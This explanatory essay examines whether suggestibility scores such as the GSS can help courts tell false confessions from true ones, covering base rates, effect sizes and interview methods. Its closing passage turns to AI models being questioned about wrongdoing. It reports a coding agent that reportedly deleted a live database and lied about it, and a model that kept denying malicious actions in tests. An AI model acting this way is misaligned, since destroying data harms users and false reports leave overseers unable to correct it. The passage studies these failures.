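The laboratory evidence doesn't confirm that suggestibility matters most in internalized false confessions, but it is too weak to count against the idea. Otgaar and colleagues report an average difference in suggestibility of *d* = 0.00 between students who internalized their confession and those who did not. The average combines two opposite results, −0.42 from Horselenberg's 2003 experiment and +0.42 from Klaver's, and has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.6.

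The average for compliance was 0.09, but one of the three results behind it came from Forrest and colleagues, who measured authoritarianism. Otgaar and colleagues used this as a substitute for compliance. The other two results were slightly negative.

An experiment by Beidas did find, as expected, that undergraduates with higher GSS 2 scores were more likely to form a false memory of what had happened in the crash. But they took the GSS after the accusation, so having given in to one experimenter could have affected their scores.

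A student's answer to a stranger's question outside the laboratory is also a rough measure of belief. A student who says "I hit the wrong key" may believe it, or may just want to end an embarrassing conversation. If some of the confessions classed as "internalized" were really compliant, any link between suggestibility and belief would be harder to detect.

### How much do individual differences matter?

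Rassin and Israëls (2014), in *False Confessions in the Lab*, reviewed 21 experiments in which 707 of 1,559 innocent participants, or 45%, confessed. They call the evidence linking personality to false confessions "meagre". Because so many ordinary people confessed, they suggest treating everyone's susceptibility to social context as the primary cause of false confessions, and other factors as strengthening or weakening it.

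Effect sizes support much of this view. Suppose 45% of people sign a confession and *d* for suggestibility is 0.33, the published average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 53% of people one standard deviation above the average would sign, and about 37% of those one standard deviation below. In Kassin and Kiechel's experiment, faster typing and a false witness together raised the share who signed from 35% to 100%. How an experimenter questions people can also matter more than their suggestibility scores.

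A gap of 16 percentage points is still not trivial, and context cannot explain why one student signs and another refuses under the same conditions. But a court using the GSS has to draw a conclusion about one person, and with a *d* of 0.33, a randomly chosen signer would outscore a randomly chosen refuser only about 59 times in 100.

Otgaar and colleagues argue that experiments underestimate the effect, partly because a student who signs a confession risks so little. Similarly, Horselenberg and colleagues suggested in 2003 that when a confession has severe consequences, few innocent people will confess, and personality may then determine who does. Rassin and Israëls point out that the pressure is also much weaker in a laboratory than in a police interview, so the balance between pressure and consequences may be similar in both settings. Nobody has measured that balance. Existing experiments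 can't settle whether personality matters more when confessions are rare, because only one to three innocent people confessed in each experiment with few confessions.

The computer-crash experiment is in one respect a favourable test for the GSS. As Russano and colleagues (2005) observe, the experimenters accuse people of an accident they could plausibly have caused. Students who have been typing quickly can't be sure they never brushed the wrong key, and the Gudjonsson and Clark model predicts that suggestibility will matter when people are uncertain in this way. A modest effect under these conditions gives little reason to expect a much larger one among suspects who remember clearly what they did.

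### Would a wider range of people show a larger effect?

Otgaar and colleagues also argue that students are too similar to one another. If everyone in an experiment has nearly the same score, the score cannot do much to distinguish those who confess from those who don't, even if it predicts confessions well in the wider population. Statisticians call this restriction of range and can estimate its effect.

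Suppose that the students' Total scores have a standard deviation of 3.2, close to the 3.3 in Horselenberg's 2003 experiment. The alleged false confessors in Gudjonsson's 1990 study had a standard deviation of 5.3. If one extra point on the GSS raises the odds of confessing by the same proportion in both populations, *d* grows in line with the standard deviation:

0.33 × (5.3 / 3.2) ≈ 0.55.

The same correction changes the 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.55 to roughly 0.17 to 0.91. Limited variation among students could therefore hide a medium effect, but it cannot explain the field studies' average of 1.09, which is twice the corrected figure and above the corrected interval. The corrected figure is much closer to the 0.47 from the 1990 study, which had a more ordinary comparison group.

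Even 0.55 is probably too high. If the uncorrected effect is 0.22, as in the recalculation, the corrected one is 0.36. The correction also assumes that all the experiments had narrow ranges, and several did not. In Horselenberg's 2006 experiment, the standard deviations for the GSS ran from 3.1 to 7.5. Forrest and colleagues measured Yield, with a standard deviation of about 2.9, almost the same as the 3.0 in the original GSS 1 sample, so their result needs almost no correction.

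Some of the students were about as suggestible as the forensic comparison groups. Horselenberg's 34 women averaged 9.2 on the GSS, compared with 8.8 for the other forensic cases in the 1990 study and 9.4 for the Icelandic prisoners who reported no false confession.

The Icelandic prisoners' scores varied more than those of the students in 2003, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. By the same formula, the laboratory effect of 0.33 would become about 0.46 in a population like this, but the actual *d* among the prisoners was −0.09. The wider range of scores did not by itself reveal an effect, though confessions made to protect friends may have hidden one.

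### Accusing people of cheating

The computer-crash experiment also has no guilty people in it, so it cannot compare true confessors with false ones.

Russano and colleagues designed a different experiment to allow that comparison. Two people work on a set of problems, some together and some alone. One of them is secretly the researchers' assistant, who in half of the sessions asks the participant for help with a problem they are supposed to solve alone. Most participants help, which breaks the rules. The experimenter then accuses every participant of cheating, including those the assistant never asked for help. Both the participant and the researchers know whether the participant cheated.

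An experiment on individual differences had used this method by 2019, although Otgaar and colleagues knew of no such research in 2021. For *The Role of Self-Esteem and Locus-of-Control in Determining Confession Outcomes* (2019), Douglass, Bain and colleagues recruited 104 adults at the Glasgow Science Centre. The interviewer didn't know who was guilty and followed an approach close to good British police practice, asking open questions before mentioning any evidence. Only three of the 46 people who confessed were innocent.

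Douglass and colleagues measured self-esteem and locus of control (whether people attribute events to their own actions or to chance), but did not use the GSS or GCS. They concluded that people who attribute events to chance are more likely to confess falsely. However, the overall statistical model was not significant, and the study had only three false confessors, too few to support that conclusion.

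A more recent version of the experiment is closer to what is needed. Haney-Caron, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Confessions*, gave 91 undergraduates an opportunity to cheat, with no assistant involved, and then accused all of them. Of those who had not cheated, 17.9% confessed. Suggestibility predicted false confession, as did age and decision-making ability. This is encouraging for the GSS because the students knew whether they had cheated, so the result cannot be due only to uncertainty about an accidental key press. But at most 16 of the 91 students confessed falsely, so any estimate of the effect's size would be imprecise.

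More realistic experiments produce fewer false confessions, so they need many more participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect (*d* = 0.5), researchers would need about 130 innocent participants if 45% of them confessed, as in the experiments that Rassin and Israëls reviewed. They would need nearly 600 at the Glasgow rate of about 3 in 54. A GSS session takes about an hour, so testing that many participants before the accusation would take nearly 600 hours.

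## How many confessions are false

To use a GSS or GCS score as evidence about a confession, a court also needs to know the base rate, which is the share of confessions that are false. A high score is much stronger grounds for doubt if 300 in every 1,000 confessions are false than if 10 are.

Nobody has directly measured the share of confessions that are false. Researchers who publish a false confession rate usually divide the number of people who falsely confessed by something other than the number of confessions, such as the number of people ever questioned by police, prisoners in a study, or known wrongful convictions. These rates range from almost zero to more than a third, and none can serve as the base rate without further work.

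### Young people questioned by the police

The most useful survey asked about true confessions as well as false ones. Gudjonsson and colleagues surveyed 10,472 Icelandic students aged 16 to 24, from every college of secondary education in the country. The police had interrogated 18.6% of them about a suspected offence. Of these, 53% said they had confessed truthfully and 7.3% said they had confessed falsely. The share of confessors who reported a false confession is therefore

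7.3 / (53 + 7.3) ≈ 12%.

The same 140 or so students make up 12% of those who confessed, 7.3% of those interrogated and about 1.4% of everyone surveyed (the published figure is 1.6%).

The 12% assumes that the students knew whether they were guilty and answered honestly. It also assumes that nobody made both a true and a false confession. That matters little, since the share would be only 14% (7.3/53) even if every false confessor had also confessed truthfully to something else. More importantly, the survey counted people, whereas a court deals with one confession at a time. The 12% applies to confessions only if false confessors made as many false confessions, on average, as true confessors made true ones.

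The data from students whom the police had interrogated only once largely avoid this last problem. Of these students, 3% reported a false confession, compared with 12% of those interrogated more than once. If 53% of the students interrogated once also confessed truthfully, about 5% of their confessions were false. If only 40% did, 7% were false.

The rise from 3% to 12% could occur even if repeat suspects were no more vulnerable. In a later Icelandic sample, reported in *A national epidemiological study investigating risk factors for police interrogation*, 47% of those interrogated more than once reported two interrogations, 33% three to five, and 20% six or more. If each interrogation carried the same 3% risk, and the last two groups averaged four and eight interrogations, about 11% of the repeat suspects would have confessed falsely at least once.

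The factors most closely associated with false confession in the 10,472-student survey were the student's own delinquency, delinquency among friends, and depression.

Other surveys of young people have produced higher rates. *Interrogation and false confessions among adolescents in seven European countries* (2009) covers 24,627 school students in Iceland, Norway, Finland, Bulgaria, Lithuania, Latvia and Russia, with an average age of 15.5. The police had questioned 2,726 of them as suspects, and 375 of those (13.8%) said they had confessed falsely. False confessors were more likely to have had treatment for substance abuse, to have been attacked and bullied, and to have committed a burglary. Among boys, the best single predictor was sexual abuse by an adult outside the family.

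*False confessions to police and their relationship with conduct disorder* (Gudjonsson, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2012) describes a repeat of the Icelandic college survey, in which 261 of 2,104 interrogated students (12.4%) reported a false confession. The increase from 7.3% is too large to attribute to chance. Police practice may have changed, or students may have become more willing to report false confessions. If the rate of true confessions had stayed at 53%, the share of confessors who reported a false confession would have risen from 12% to 19%.

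The later Icelandic sample combined these college students with younger pupils, and 14.7% of those interrogated reported making a false confession. The rate was 20.0% at ages 14 to 16 and 10.3% at ages 17 to 24, so the base rate for adults could be well below the rate for children.

### How many of the people questioned are guilty

The share of false confessions also depends on whom the police question. Gudjonsson told Sutton (2013), in *A thirst to learn the truth*, that about 67% of young people questioned in Iceland were guilty, compared with about 44% in other European countries.

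In a survey of 10,472 young Icelandic students, 53% of those interrogated confessed truthfully and 7.3% confessed falsely. If 67% of those interrogated were guilty, then 79% of the guilty and 22% of the innocent confessed. If guilty and innocent people confessed at these rates in a country where only 44 of every 100 people interrogated were guilty, about 35 would confess truthfully and 12 falsely, so 26% of the confessors would be innocent.

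The 26% combines figures from different surveys, so it is only a rough guide. But the calculation shows that the base rate can double without any change in how suggestible suspects are or how hard the police press them. Officers who bring in suspects on weak evidence will hear more false confessions because they question more innocent people.

### Prisoners over a lifetime

Prisoners report more false confessions than students do. In the Icelandic study *The psychological characteristics of 'false confessors'*, 12% of prisoners reported one. Gudjonsson puts the rate at about 20% across studies of Icelandic prisoners and of ordinary suspects at police stations, and at 33.4% among Scottish prisoners. In the United States, the Florida radio station WLRN reported that more than a third of the incarcerated adolescents in a study led by the psychologist Lindsay Malloy claimed to have made a false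 admission to legal authorities.

These are lifetime figures, so a man who has confessed truthfully 20 times and falsely once counts as a false confessor. Even if a third of prisoners have confessed falsely at some point, false confessions could still be a small minority of all their confessions.

The German forensic patients show how large this effect can be, because Volbert and colleagues asked how often the police had interviewed them. Of the 153 patients, 124 had confessed at least once when guilty and 24 at least once when innocent. Counting people, as in the Icelandic calculation, gives 24/(124 + 24), or 16%.

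Counting confessions gives a much lower figure. The patients averaged 14.7 interviews about offences they had committed, or roughly 2,250 in all. The police had also interviewed 95 of the patients when they were innocent, an average of three times each, or about 290 interviews in all. The 24 false confessors made 38 false confessions. The researchers don't give the number of true confessions. If the patients confessed in half of the interviews about their own offences, 38 of about 1,160 confessions were false, or 3%. If they confessed in 30% of those interviews, the share was 5%. A few patients with very long records (one reported 150 interviews) raise the average, so these results are also rough.

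### Wrongful convictions

The most widely quoted percentages come from lists of exonerations, meaning cases in which the authorities cleared someone after a conviction. Kassin and colleagues give three:

- In the US National Registry of Exonerations, which has more than 3,600 cases, 13% of the people wrongfully convicted had confessed.
- Among US exonerations based on DNA, false confessions contributed to nearly 30%. This includes cases in which a co-defendant's confession implicated the innocent person.
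- In the European Registry of Exonerations, which then had 136 cases, 37% involved false confessions.

More recent counts are slightly lower. *Just as I Expected* puts the DNA figure at about 25% of roughly 642 cases, and *European exonerations* reports 51 of 144 cases, or 35.4%, as of May 2026.

All these figures show what share of the people who turned out to be innocent had confessed. A court needs to know the chance that someone who has confessed is innocent, which can be very different. In a hypothetical group of about 10,000 convicted people, 5,000 confessed truthfully. If one conviction in 1,000 is wrong and 13% of the wrongly convicted had confessed, there will be about 1.3 false confessions, or 0.03% of all confessions. If one conviction in 20 is wrong, there will be about 65, or 1.3%. So even with the registry figure fixed at 13%, the share of confessions that are false could differ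 about 50-fold.

Registries also cover an unusual selection of cases. They leave out people whom the police or prosecutors cleared before trial, people who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and whose cases were never re-examined, and people who served their sentence and did not pursue the case further. Murder is heavily overrepresented, and confessions are more common in those cases, appearing in 23% of the homicide exonerations in the US registry and 61% of those based on DNA. The founders of the European registry all specialise in false confessions and acknowledge that they may have come across more such cases as a result. An older German study by Peters, which Volbert and colleagues summarise, started from 724 acquittals at retrial between 1951 and 1964, and only about 7% of those defendants had confessed.

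### The case for a much lower figure

Michael Welner, Matt DeLisi and Theresa Janusewski put the sceptics' case in a 2024 review, *False Confessions*. They cite the legal scholar Paul Cassell, who in 1998 multiplied the number of convictions by an assumed rate of wrongful conviction and by the share of wrongful convictions due to false confessions. They report the result as one in 30,000 convictions, or 0.006%, although one in 30,000 is about 0.003%. Even using the higher figure, if half of convicted people had confessed, only about 0.012% of confessions would be false, a thousandth of the 12% from the Icelandic survey.

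Much of the gap arises because Cassell's estimate covers only false confessions that end in a wrongful conviction. It excludes every case in which the police, a prosecutor or a jury noticed the mistake. It also depends on the assumed rate of wrongful conviction. With the US registry's 13%, a result of 0.006% implies that only about one conviction in 2,200 is wrong. Richard Leo and Richard Ofshe replied that the records needed for a sound estimate did not exist.

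The sceptics' criticism of self-reports is harder to dismiss. The surveys had no check on the answers, and Welner and colleagues point out that frequent lying is a sign of antisocial personality, which is common in the groups surveyed. In the Scottish study, 7.8% of the inmates said they had confessed falsely six or more times.

The later Icelandic survey has a similarly odd result. Forty-eight young people reported six or more false confessions, but only 254 reported six or more interrogations. Unless some confessed to several offences at once, nearly one in five of the most frequently interrogated had confessed falsely at least six times. Some may have repeatedly taken the blame for friends. Others may just have ticked the most extreme box on an anonymous form that took up to 80 minutes to complete. Even a few careless answers can distort the estimate when the true rate is low. If 4 in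 every 100 interrogated students in the 2006 survey wrongly reported a false confession, they would account for more than half of the 7.3% who reported one.

Welner and colleagues also question what kind of false confession these studies detect. More than 62% of the Scottish prisoners who reported one said they had confessed mainly to cover for somebody else. Only 4% said they had confessed to end their contact with the police, and only one person mentioned a threat. About 85% of the offences were non-violent. A calculation about suggestibility should leave confessions made to protect someone out of the numerator. If 62% of the Icelandic students' false confessions were of this kind, the rest would be 2.8/(53 + 2.8), or 5%, of the total.

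### A range to use

The table shows the adjustments that the evidence allows. The second row shows the result if half of the students who reported a false confession were guilty, and the last row uses the German patients' own figure of 63% for the share of confessions made to protect the real offender.

| Starting point | Adjustment | Share of confessions that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic students | None | 12% |
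| Icelandic students | Half of the reported false confessions were true | 6% |
| Icelandic students | Leaving out confessions made to protect someone | 5% |
| Icelandic students interrogated once | 53% assumed to confess truthfully | 5% |
| German patients | Counting confessions instead of people | 3% |
| German patients | Same, leaving out confessions made to protect someone | 1% |

A range of 1% to 12%, with 5% as a middle value, is defensible for confessions in general. A value of 25% is also reasonable to try for suspects aged 14 or 15, or where the police question many innocent people. The range is least reliable for murder, because the self-reports mostly concern lesser offences. Only two of the 24 German false confessors mentioned a homicide. A possible life sentence gives both innocent and guilty suspects more reason to hold out, and detectives usually press harder in murder cases.

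The base rate of false confessions should be higher among retracted confessions, which are the ones psychologists usually assess. Suppose that half of innocent confessors retract, but only one in 20 guilty confessors does. If 5% of all confessions are false, then out of 1,000 confessions, 25 innocent people and about 48 guilty ones will retract, so 34% of the retracted confessions will be false. If 1% of all confessions are false, that share falls to 9%, and if 12% are false, it rises to 58%. Nobody has measured either retraction rate, so calculations about a disputed confession have to allow for a base rate anywhere from about 10% to 60%.

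## How well a cut-off score would separate false confessions from true ones

Suppose an expert treats a confession as doubtful whenever the person's GSS score is above a fixed cut-off. This rule will flag some false confessions and miss others, and it will also flag some true ones. How often each happens depends on how far apart the scores of false and true confessors are, where the cut-off is, and how many confessions are false.

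No published study appears to have tested a GSS or GCS cut-off against confessions known to be true or false. The studies that Otgaar and colleagues reviewed compare group averages, so the error rates of a cut-off have to be estimated from effect sizes.

### Four ways to describe a cut-off

Sensitivity is the share of false confessions that the cut-off flags, and specificity is the share of true confessions that it does not flag. Neither depends on how common false confessions are.

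Positive predictive value is the share of flagged confessions that are false. A court cares most about this figure, and it depends heavily on the base rate of false confessions.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if the confession is false than if it is true:

likelihood ratio of a high score = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

likelihood ratio of a low score = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

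Multiplying the odds that a confession is false by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If 120 of 1,000 confessions are false, the odds are 120 to 880, or 0.136. A result with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises them to 0.273, a probability of 21%.

### A thousand confessions

Suppose 120 of 1,000 confessions are false. That 12% rate comes from the Icelandic student survey and is the top of the plausible range for confessions in general. Suppose also that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread among true and false confessors, and that the cut-off flags 10% of true confessors.

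A cut-off that 10% of true confessors exceed lies 1.28 standard deviations above their average. If false confessors average 1.09 standard deviations higher than true confessors (*d* = 1.09, the average for field studies), the cut-off is 0.19 standard deviations above the false confessors' average, and 42% of them would exceed it. If *d* is 0.33, the average for laboratory experiments, only 17% would. The table also includes the *d* of 0.47 recalculated from Gudjonsson's 1990 study.

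| Effect size | False confessions flagged | False confessions missed | True confessions flagged | Flagged confessions that are false | Unflagged confessions that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.33 | 20 | 100 | 88 | 19% | 11% |
| *d* = 0.47 | 25 | 95 | 88 | 22% | 11% |
| *d* = 1.09 | 51 | 69 | 88 | 37% | 8% |

Even with the largest effect, most flagged confessions are true and most false ones go unflagged. The area under the curve, which summarizes a test's performance across all possible cut-offs, is 0.78 for a *d* of 1.09 and 0.59 for a *d* of 0.33. Random guessing would give 0.5.

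A low score gives a court very little information about whether a confession is false. It reduces the chance that the confession is false from 12% to 8% if we assume the larger effect, and to 11% if we assume the smaller one. A prosecutor who argues that a defendant's ordinary GSS score supports the confession is relying on a likelihood ratio between 0.64 and 0.92.

A score just above the cut-off is also weaker evidence of a false confession than the figures in the table, because those figures cover everyone flagged, including people with much higher scores. If true confessors scored like the other forensic cases in the 1990 study, the cut-off would be a Total of about 16. The likelihood ratio for a defendant who scored exactly 16 would be about 1.4 with the smaller effect and 2.2 with the larger one, compared with 1.7 and 4.2 for the whole flagged group. The chance that this defendant's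 confession was false would rise from 12% to between 16% and 23%. Because of measurement error, the same defendant might also score below the cut-off on another day.

All these figures are based on effect sizes from studies that did not compare false confessors with true ones. If guilty people who confess are also more suggestible than average, a cut-off score will separate the two groups less well than the table shows.

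### When false confessions are rarer

If only 1% of confessions are false, 1,000 confessions include 10 false ones and 990 true ones. The same cut-off flags 99 of the true confessions and either 4 of the false ones (if *d* is 1.09) or 2 (if *d* is 0.33). An expert who told the court that a flagged confession was probably false would be wrong at least 95% of the time.

The next table shows the chance that a confession is false before and after the test, for several base rates. The 34% figure comes from the earlier illustration of retracted confessions.

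| Before the test | High score, *d* = 0.33 | High score, *d* = 1.09 | Low score, *d* = 0.33 | Low score, *d* = 1.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 8% | 18% | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| 12% | 19% | 37% | 11% | 8% |
| 34% | 47% | 69% | 32% | 25% |

The last row is the most favourable to the test. If 34% of retracted confessions are false, a high score could raise the probability that a particular one is false above 50%. A high score could not do this without the retraction, and the 34% rests on guesses about how often guilty and innocent people retract. The row also assumes that guilty people who retract are no more suggestible than other guilty people, which nobody has shown.

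### Moving the cut-off

A stricter cut-off wrongly flags fewer true confessions as false, but it misses more of the false ones. The table is again based on 120 false confessions in 1,000.

| True confessions flagged | False confessions flagged, *d* = 0.33 | Flags that are correct | False confessions flagged, *d* = 1.09 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 3 | 24% | 13 | 60% |
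| 44 (5%) | 11 | 20% | 35 | 44% |
| 88 (10%) | 20 | 19% | 51 | 37% |
| 220 (25%) | 44 | 17% | 79 | 27% |
| 440 (50%) | 76 | 15% | 103 | 19% |

With the larger effect, a strict enough cut-off flags more false confessions than true ones. A cut-off that flags equal numbers would catch about 25 of each and miss the other 95 false confessions. With the smaller effect, the cut-off would have to be about six standard deviations above the average to flag equal numbers, and nobody would score that high.

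A lenient cut-off that caught 90% of the false confessions would also wrongly flag 507 of the 880 true ones under the larger effect and 730 under the smaller one. An expert can choose which kind of error to make more often, but only a larger difference between the two groups' scores would reduce both.

### How the interview compares with the score

How police conduct an interview seems to matter more than the suspect's score. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) compared three approaches to interviewing by combining 29 laboratory studies in which the researchers knew who was guilty.

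An accusatorial interviewer assumes the suspect is guilty and tries to get a confession. The interviewer rejects denials, exaggerates or invents evidence, and offers excuses that make the offence seem less serious. The best-known version is the Reid technique, which is widely taught to police in the United States. An information-gathering interviewer builds rapport, asks for a full account and then tests it against the evidence. Police in the United Kingdom, Norway, Australia and New Zealand use a version called PEACE. In direct questioning, which served as the control condition, the experimenter asks whether the person did it or asks them to sign a statement.

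The odds that an innocent person would confess were 4.41 times as high with an accusatorial approach as with information-gathering (95% interval 1.77 to 10.97), and 3.03 times as high as with direct questioning (1.83 to 5.02). The first figure was 3.83 in a 2023 version of the analysis, and Kassin and colleagues quote that number in their 2025 review.

Catlin and colleagues rate the certainty of both results as moderate. Only seven studies directly compared accusatorial and information-gathering interviews, most participants were American students, and journals may have been more likely to publish studies that found an effect. Even the lower end of the interval, 1.77, would be a substantial effect.

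The usual formula converts an odds ratio of 4.41 to a *d* of about 0.82, and the earlier 3.83 to about 0.74. Both are more than twice the 0.33 for suggestibility in laboratory experiments. With a *d* of 0.33, each extra standard deviation on the GSS multiplies the odds of a false confession by about 1.39. To match the interview's effect of 4.41, a person would have to score 4.5 standard deviations higher, which is wider than the gap between the least suggestible 2% of people and the most suggestible 2%. With a *d* of 1.09, about 1.4 standard deviations would be enough, but the 1.09 comes from field studies with very different comparison groups.

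The type of interview also changes the base rate, which is the share of confessions that are false. Suppose the police question 1,000 suspects, 800 of whom are guilty, and that information-gathering interviews lead 60% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent to confess. There will be 480 true confessions and 20 false ones, so 4% of confessions are false. If switching to accusatorial interviews multiplies an innocent suspect's odds of confessing by 4.41, 33% of the innocent will confess. If the guilty confess as often as before, there will then be 66 false confessions, or 12% of the total.

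Guilty people may confess less often in accusatorial interviews than in information-gathering ones. Catlin and colleagues found that the odds of a true confession were 0.55 times as high in accusatorial interviews, although the interval, from 0.29 to 1.05, just includes no difference. If the odds ratio is 0.55, 15% of the confessions in the example would be false.

### Reading the score and the interview together

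A confession has its own likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which guilty people confess divided by the rate at which innocent people do. Rassin and Israëls call this ratio the confession's diagnostic value and give figures from the cheating experiment by Russano and colleagues.

| Interview tactic | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed | Diagnostic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 6% | 7.7 |
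| Offer of a deal | 72% | 14% | 5.1 |
| Playing down the offence | 81% | 18% | 4.5 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.0 |

Using both tactics produced the most true confessions, but it also made a confession much weaker evidence of guilt. If 90% of accused people are guilty, about 1.4% of confessions obtained with neither tactic will be false, compared with about 5.2% of those obtained with both. An expert who knows only that the suspect confessed cannot tell which figure applies.

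The likelihood ratio for the score can be multiplied by the one for the interview only if a high score means the same thing in every interview, and there is good reason to think it doesn't. Under the Gudjonsson and Clark model, a suggestible person gives way in response to a suggestion. If the recording shows an officer asking a few open questions and the suspect volunteering an account, the suspect's response to leading questions has little to do with the confession.

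Suppose that suggestibility makes no difference in information-gathering interviews but has a *d* of 0.8 in accusatorial ones. In the example of 1,000 suspects, a flagged score would leave the chance of a false confession at 4% after an information-gathering interview but raise it from 12% to 30% after an accusatorial one. An expert who reported a high score without describing the interview could then lead a court to overestimate or underestimate that chance. Nobody has measured the two effects separately in real interviews.

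Very strong pressure can also make the score irrelevant. If nearly everyone would give in, as in the harshest version of the computer-crash experiment, an average score doesn't make the confession more trustworthy. Suggestibility should be most informative in interviews that put some pressure on the suspect but not enough to make most people give in.

The record can also show where the details in a confession came from. In 1963 someone murdered two young women in New York, and detectives later questioned George Whitmore, aged 19, for 26 hours without recording the interrogation. They obtained a 61-page confession full of accurate details that the public did not know. Whitmore had been in New Jersey on the day of the murders, watching Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech on television. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett found accurate, unpublished details in 95% of the known false confessions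 he studied.

A full recording would let an expert check whether the suspect or an officer first mentioned each detail, and whether the suspect changed their account after a leading question or an accusation of lying. Yield and Shift measure these same responses, but in a test about a stranger's story rather than in the interview that produced the confession. If a suspect with a low GSS score repeatedly gave way in the recorded interview, the recording should count for more than the score.

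### Should the experts have tested Kim V.?

The facts are in dispute in the case of Kim V., the Dutch mother who said she had confessed so that she could attend her children's cremation. She first told the police that a man had come to her apartment and attacked the children, who were two years old and six months old. The police saw bloodstains on her clothes and arrested her.

The three experts who disagreed about measuring her suggestibility were two cognitive psychologists and one legal psychologist. The appellate court gave them only the interrogation tapes. Only the legal psychologist asked for more material, including reports on her mental health.

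There is a reasonable case for testing her. The tapes show how the officers behaved, but they may not show whether she was unusually easy to influence. A court also can't rely on its impression of the confession. Kassin and others recorded prisoners confessing to their own crimes and inventing confessions to crimes they had not committed. Neither students nor police investigators were good at telling the two apart, and the police were more confident. Otgaar and colleagues argue that an expert should consider a suggestibility test alongside an analysis of how the police obtained the confession and as much other information as possible. They add that researchers have examined the GSS more thoroughly than many other psychological tests used in court.

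Kim V.'s own explanation for confessing is a reason not to rely on her GSS score. She said that she had confessed to get something she wanted, not that the police had persuaded her that she killed her children or confused her about what had happened. Confessing for that reason is compliance, which is measured with the GCS rather than the GSS, and she had an obvious reason to fake a high GCS score. Her time in custody, her children's deaths and the prosecution could also have affected either score.

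If there was a 34% chance before the test that her confession was false, a high GSS score would have raised it to between 47% and 69%, while a low score would have reduced it only to between 25% and 32%. A judge who hears that a defendant is "not suggestible" may well treat this as strong support for the confession, when it should barely change the estimate. The 34% is a rough figure for retracted confessions of every kind and may not apply to a murder case.

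In this case, her explanation could be tested more directly with the tapes than with either scale. The tapes might show whether an officer linked the confession to the cremation, whether she asked about the cremation before she confessed, and whether she described anything about the stabbings that the police had not already mentioned. The bloodstains also needed explaining, and no personality test could do that. A GSS score would have been worth collecting only as minor additional evidence, and only if the experts had explained beforehand how little an average result would mean.

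### What confession experts agree on

Most specialists accept that suggestible people are at greater risk. *On the General Acceptance of Confessions Research* (Kassin, Redlich and colleagues, 2018) asked 87 experts from several countries to judge 30 statements about confessions and related psychology. One statement was that people with "compliant or suggestible personalities" are particularly vulnerable to influence during an interrogation, and 91% of the experts thought this reliable enough to present in court. The study counted 80% as a consensus.

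The experts were more cautious about testifying to this themselves, with 74% willing to do so. More of them (94%) accepted that false evidence can increase the risk of a false confession, and 87% would say so in court. Only 11% believed that most jurors already knew about the effect of false evidence, compared with 37% for the effect of a suggestible personality.

The survey supports a general statement about vulnerable people, but it doesn't validate a score. It had no questions about whether the GSS can identify a false confession, which cut-off an expert should use, or how many true confessions that cut-off would flag. The researchers still conclude that psychological assessments on these issues also appear to be generally accepted. That goes further than the answers justify, because an expert can believe that suggestible people are at risk and still doubt that a test can show which confessions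 are false.

The distinction has legal consequences in the United States. Some state courts use the *Frye* standard, which depends on whether specialists generally accept the science, and the survey is useful evidence on that question. Federal courts and most states use some form of the *Daubert* standard, under which a judge can also consider whether a method has a known error rate. No known error rate exists for using a GSS cut-off to separate false confessions from true ones.

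### Three uses for a score

The harshest use of a score would be to discard a confession because of it. With 120 false confessions in 1,000 and the cut-off that flags 10% of true confessors, a court that discarded every flagged confession would lose 88 true ones to remove either 20 or 51 false ones. At a base rate of 1%, it would lose 99 true ones to remove 2 or 4. In both cases, most of the false confessions would remain. Under every available estimate of the effect, a score alone is insufficient reason to discard a confession. A court that rejects a confession should base its decision mainly on the interview and the other evidence.

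A score works better as a reason to examine a case more closely. Suppose reviewers can always recognise a false confession once they examine the full file. At a base rate of 12%, they would have to read about eight randomly chosen files to find each false confession. If they read only flagged files, they would need about five with the smaller effect, or fewer than three with the larger one. At a base rate of 1%, they would need 100 randomly chosen files, compared with 59 flagged files with the smaller effect or 24 with the larger one. Using scores this way could save a review body a lot of work if it already had them.

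Reviewers might wrongly treat unflagged files as cleared, although these contain most of the false confessions. A score should therefore add cases to the review list but never remove them. Reviewers could also select files by interview length, the suspect's age or the use of false evidence, which they can find in the record without testing anyone.

The third use is to plan safeguards before an interview. A mistake does much less harm here, since an unnecessary lawyer or a few extra breaks do little to hinder an investigation. The existing research also fits this use better, because laboratory experiments test which innocent people give in, and an officer planning an interview needs to know that. The experiments behind the 0.33 are less help to a court judging a confession afterwards, because they included no guilty people. A suspect tested before the interview also has less reason to fake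 a high score, since there is no confession to retract.

The main obstacle is that the police could not give every suspect an hour-long GSS session. They can more easily ask about age, learning disabilities and mental health. Kassin and colleagues recommend that vulnerable adults and young suspects have a defence lawyer present and, where necessary, an appropriate adult, an independent person who helps them understand and take part in the interview. They also want the police to record every interview in full.

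These protections need to be automatic, because innocent people often give up the ones they have to ask for. In an experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, 81% of innocent participants agreed to waive their rights to silence and a lawyer, compared with 36% of guilty ones. Most of the innocent participants said they did so because they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide.

GSS scores would be a poor way to decide which suspects get safeguards, even if testing were free and instant. In the example of 1,000 suspects, accusatorial interviews produced 66 false confessions. If safeguards always worked, giving them only to suspects above the cut-off would prevent 11 of the 66 with the smaller effect and 28 with the larger one. Switching everyone to information-gathering interviews would prevent 46 without any testing.

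## Whether a susceptibility score can tell us when to trust an AI's confession

Developers of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, also question their models about wrongdoing, such as whether a model cheated on a task or is hiding a goal. Much of their worry has been about false denials. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) mentions a coding agent from Replit that reportedly deleted a live company database and lied to the user about it. The paper also cites tests in which OpenAI's o1 model mostly kept denying malicious actions it had taken.

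Some models make the opposite mistake and answer yes when the truth is no. A developer who believes a false admission may retrain or withdraw a sound model, and a developer who has seen many false admissions may ignore a true one. A test like the GSS might show which models' admissions deserve less weight.

### OpenAI's confession training

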